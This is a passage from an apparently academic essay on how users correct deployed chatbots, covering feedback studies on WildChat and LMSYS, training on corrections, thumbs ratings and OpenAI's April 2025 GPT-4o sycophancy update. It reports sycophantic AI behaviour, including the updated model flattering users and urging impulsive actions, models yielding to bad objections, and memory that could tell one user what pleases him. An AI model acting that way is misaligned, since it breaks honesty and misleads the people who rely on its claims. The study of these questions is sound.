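Good test results will not satisfy anyone who distinguishes conforming to norms from participating in them. Muhammad cites Brandom's view that no pattern of moves by one individual is enough for commitment, because commitment is a social status. On that view, testing the model alone could never establish whether it participates in norms, and researchers would also need to study how people respond to what it says.

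## Corrections that users give to deployed chatbots

If commitment is a social status, it matters how people treat what chatbots tell them, and their conversations are the best record of this. Most research uses two public collections. WildChat contains conversations with OpenAI's models from people who got free access in exchange for sharing their chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people go to test models. Researchers search both collections for messages in which a user objects to an answer without being asked for feedback.

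### How often users object

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 300 multi-turn conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and kept the 223 that were in English and inoffensive. They found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of these. Users repeated or rephrased their request 37 times and asked for clarification 24 times. They said the model was wrong and corrected it 18 times, said it was wrong without correcting it 13 times, and praised it 9 times.

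The 18 corrections would include both "That date is wrong, the treaty was signed in 1920", which disputes a claim, and "No, I wanted...", which only corrects the model's understanding of a request. Even counting both kinds, at most 8% of the conversations contained a correction. The requests for clarification include questions like "Are you sure?", which come closest to challenging a speaker's entitlement to a claim. People who rephrase a request give up on the answer without disputing anything in it.

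Later studies used broader or narrower definitions. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to look for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a similar model to find messages in which users repeated a request and added feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations themselves, message by message. The table leaves out their LMSYS conversations, which came from a set already known to contain feedback.

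| Study | Source | What counted | How common it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, 2024 | 223 LMSYS conversations | Any explicit feedback | 35% of conversations |
| Shi and colleagues | 148,715 WildChat conversations | Satisfaction or dissatisfaction | 12.8% of conversations |
| Jin and colleagues | WildChat | Another attempt, with feedback | 26.5% of user messages |
| Liu and colleagues | 34 WildChat conversations | Any feedback | 30 of 34 second messages |

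None of these figures measures how often users correct factual errors. Jin and colleagues, for example, also count users who only add detail to a request. They found that after the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were further attempts with feedback, probably because satisfied users have left by then. Shi and colleagues have a separate label for users who point out a factual mistake or a self-contradiction. In a sample that people checked, this was one of the two most common reasons for dissatisfaction, but only about 4% of all messages expressed dissatisfaction.

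### Which answers draw an objection

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, collected 1,777 WildChat conversations in which the chatbot clearly disagreed or agreed with a user's opinion and the user then replied. Users pushed back more often after the chatbot disagreed (20.5% of cases) than after it agreed (8.2%).

Whether the chatbot was right affected pushback less than whether it disagreed with the user. When it disagreed, users pushed back 19.3% of the time if a model judged the chatbot right and 23.8% if the model judged it wrong. When it agreed, the figures were 7.2% and 12.2%. A second model judged some of the disagreements, and its judgements gave a wider gap, with pushback at 14% when the chatbot was right and 27% when it was wrong, so the main figures may understate how well users notice errors. Still, a developer who trained a model to avoid whatever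 drew objections would partly be training it not to disagree.

This pattern can disappear when a language model plays the user. A GPT-6 model in that role pushed back as often when the chatbot agreed with it as when the chatbot disagreed, and it did so mainly when the chatbot was wrong. In one conversation, a real user had argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot had agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while the simulated user attacked it, even though the simulated user was supposed to have made that argument. Some other models imitated real users better.

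Many errors draw no objection from users. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 examine 100,000 WildChat conversations. It found failures in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The 79% figure exaggerates users' silence, because most of the conversations ended after one answer and so contain no reaction to it. In longer conversations, the share was 50%. The researchers also gave 2,000 of the old prompts to newer models, which failed much less often, but there were no users to react to the new answers.

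Users may also lack the knowledge to object. *WildClaims* counts 121,905 factual claims in 3,000 WildChat conversations, about 41 per conversation, which is too many to check in passing. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that 9 of 12 answers containing factual claims had at least one error, and that two users chose the answer with the most mistakes. Users who do challenge a chatbot don't always have good grounds. An expert on Italian comics kept testing the model until it made something up, but another user dismissed correct answers about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda.

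### What happens to one correction

Suppose a chatbot tells Ben that the Treaty of Trianon, which set Hungary's borders after the First World War, was signed in 1919 and had its centenary in 2019. Ben looks it up and writes, "That date is wrong. The treaty was signed in 1920."

The chatbot can reply in the same conversation, where it should both withdraw 1919 and move the centenary to 2020. This reply is the only place Ben is certain to see the effect of his objection, but he can learn little from an apology alone because models also yield to bad objections. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to compare chatbots' answers before and after negative feedback. It scored the later answer higher in 58% of LMSYS cases and 74% of WildChat cases. The scores measure quality, so they don't show how often a chatbot acknowledged its mistake.

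A product with memory might store the correction for Ben's later conversations. *LiveAsset* (2026) describes such a system for coding agents, one that stores what it learns from users' corrections with excerpts from the original messages. With the excerpt, anyone who later doubts 1920 can see that it is based on what Ben said. But corrections often mix facts with preferences. Of 331 corrective or clarifying messages to coding agents, 178 identified something wrong with the work and 131 expressed a preference. If a memory recorded only that Ben prefers 1920, the chatbot would say 1920 to please him and still tell Carla 1919.

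The correction might instead become a training example. In Shi and colleagues' method, GPT-4 summarises what the user wants, then writes a new answer with that summary as an instruction. Training favours the new answer over the one the user complained about. Jin and colleagues have a model rewrite the answer in light of the user's message, and discard the rewrite if a reward model scores it below the original. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) skips the rewrite and applies Hübotter and colleagues' token-by-token method to users' messages. Training then makes "1919" less likely to the extent that Ben's message leads the model to treat it as wrong.

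None of these procedures involves looking up the treaty. Ben said 1920 was correct, but the first two methods treat it as something he wants in the answer. If he had been wrong, a model that accepted his correction would have learned his error.

The model that learns from Ben's correction may not be the one he corrected, either. Kleine Buening and colleagues train Qwen and Olmo models on complaints about answers from OpenAI's models. Jin and colleagues keep the users' messages but replace the original answers with ones that Llama generated to fit the conversation. A complaint that ChatGPT got a date wrong could therefore follow a Llama answer that got it right.

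Kleine Buening and colleagues say that developers typically discard the information in users' follow-up messages. Even if training on Ben's correction succeeds, nobody tells Ben or the people who read 1919 before him and believed it. Ben knew enough to check, but the readers who most needed a correction never sent one. If Löhr is right that a speaker owes a claim to the particular person who hears it, retraining does nothing to settle what the chatbot, or the company behind it, owed those readers.

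### How well corrections work as training data

The evidence that users' words improve a model is mixed. In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to extract 173,859 pieces of feedback from LMSYS-Chat-1M. When they checked the method against hand-labelled conversations, only 43% of what it extracted was correct, and it found 58% of the real cases. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on answers that users had praised. GPT-4 rated the trained model above the original 78% of the time. It also rated a model trained on randomly chosen chats above the original 75% of the time, so most of the gain evidently came from training on chats of any kind.

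Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of users' complaints helps in training models. They had GPT-4o-mini write two sets of new answers to questions that had drawn complaints, one with the complaint in view and one from scratch, and trained two small models on each set. The table shows the results with WildChat data. MT-Bench consists of short questions written by people, and WildBench consists of longer requests from real users.

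| Training answers | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Users' complaints improved performance on the short questions but reduced it on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess users' unstated wishes may make a model follow detailed instructions less closely.

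Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the usual evaluations are at fault. They had Gemini 3 Flash insert errors into good answers, such as a swapped name or a reversed cause and effect, and write objections to those errors. The same model and the smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to repair the answers. The table shows how often they succeeded.

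| Objection | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

More specific objections helped more, especially for the weaker model. Ben's message is of the last kind, so it is hardly surprising that a model can give the right date after reading it.

With real complaints, feedback raised the success rate from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. But when only the answer written with feedback had solved the problem, a judge model chose that answer in only 34% of Gemini's cases and 54% of Qwen's. The judge seems to have favored better style and missed the fix. This could explain Liu and colleagues' result, but the measure of success on real complaints is weak. It agreed poorly with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect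 agreement), and it tested whether the new answer addressed the complaint, not whether the complaint was right. The experiment also revised answers without training any model.

The same researchers had a model decide whether each complaint should affect answers to everyone who asks the same question. The model judged that about 48% should. Ben's correction would qualify, but a request to make a pasta recipe vegan would not.

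Jin and colleagues report larger gains, but most of the improvement didn't depend on users' complaints. Their model's answers beat the original ChatGPT answers 32.5% of the time before training, 46.3% after training on rewrites made without the user's feedback, and 52.0% after training on rewrites made with it. Training on unfiltered rewrites produced only about a tenth of the improvement. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on about 14,000 conversations without rewrites and got small gains, such as Qwen3-8B's rise from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval.

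No public collection contains enough real corrections of complex reasoning, so Jin and colleagues made their own from 10,000 faulty PRM800K solutions. A simulated user says something like "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", without giving the answer. Training on these exchanges raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. Human labellers had already found the mistakes, so the simulated objections were always justified, but developers can't assume the same of objections from real users.

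### Thumbs up and the GPT-4o update

Most chatbots also have buttons for rating an answer, but people seldom use them. In a chat tool for software developers, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found ratings on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. The ratings people do give can be mostly positive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that about three quarters of the ratings for Anthropic's Claude in October and November 2024 were thumbs up. Written feedback is mostly negative, with about 15 complaints for every piece of praise in the data that Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted in 2024. They point out that correcting a model may get the user a better answer, while thanking it has less practical benefit.

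A thumbs down doesn't show what was wrong, and ratings can easily favour a false answer. Suppose 1,000 people read that the Treaty of Trianon dates from 1919, and 50 of them know the date is wrong. If 10% of those 50 click thumbs down, and 2% of the other 950 click thumbs up because the answer is clear, the false date gets 19 positive ratings and 5 negative ones.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a related problem with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and down. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the new reward, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour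 agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the episode can't show how much the users' ratings contributed.

Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but trial users seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. The company finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks it is risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

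This was accountability "only in aggregate", as Schlangen puts it. OpenAI, rather than GPT-4o, answered for what happened. It explained itself in public, accepted that interpreting feedback was "ultimately our responsibility" and replaced the model. Its explanation describes no attempt to contact people who had received bad advice.

### Whether users' corrections bind a chatbot

Chat logs can show that some people treat a chatbot's sentences as claims. Unprompted by a researcher, these users dispute what the chatbot says, ask whether it is sure and point out contradictions. But Ben's message is ambiguous, because he may think the chatbot owes him a retraction, or he may just be adjusting a tool, like someone refining a search engine query. The logs would be more informative if they showed whether he asked for a source, or later told Carla that she could rely on what the chatbot had said.

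WildChat can't show whether people hold a chatbot to its claims from one conversation to the next. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) notes that WildChat users had no accounts and that the chatbot remembered nothing from earlier conversations. Ben could not have returned the next day and asked why it was saying 1919 again after conceding the point. Researchers could study this in products with memory if companies shared the data.

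A community can hold the wrong party responsible. Medieval courts tried pigs for killing children, and the trials did not make the pigs answerable. In the same way, chatbots wouldn't owe reasons merely because enough people treated them as if they did, though someone who follows Brandom might say that being bound consists in such a widespread practice of correction. Whether chatbots are more like pigs or colleagues depends on what they can do with an objection and whether anyone is right to expect an answer from them, and counting objections can't settle either question.
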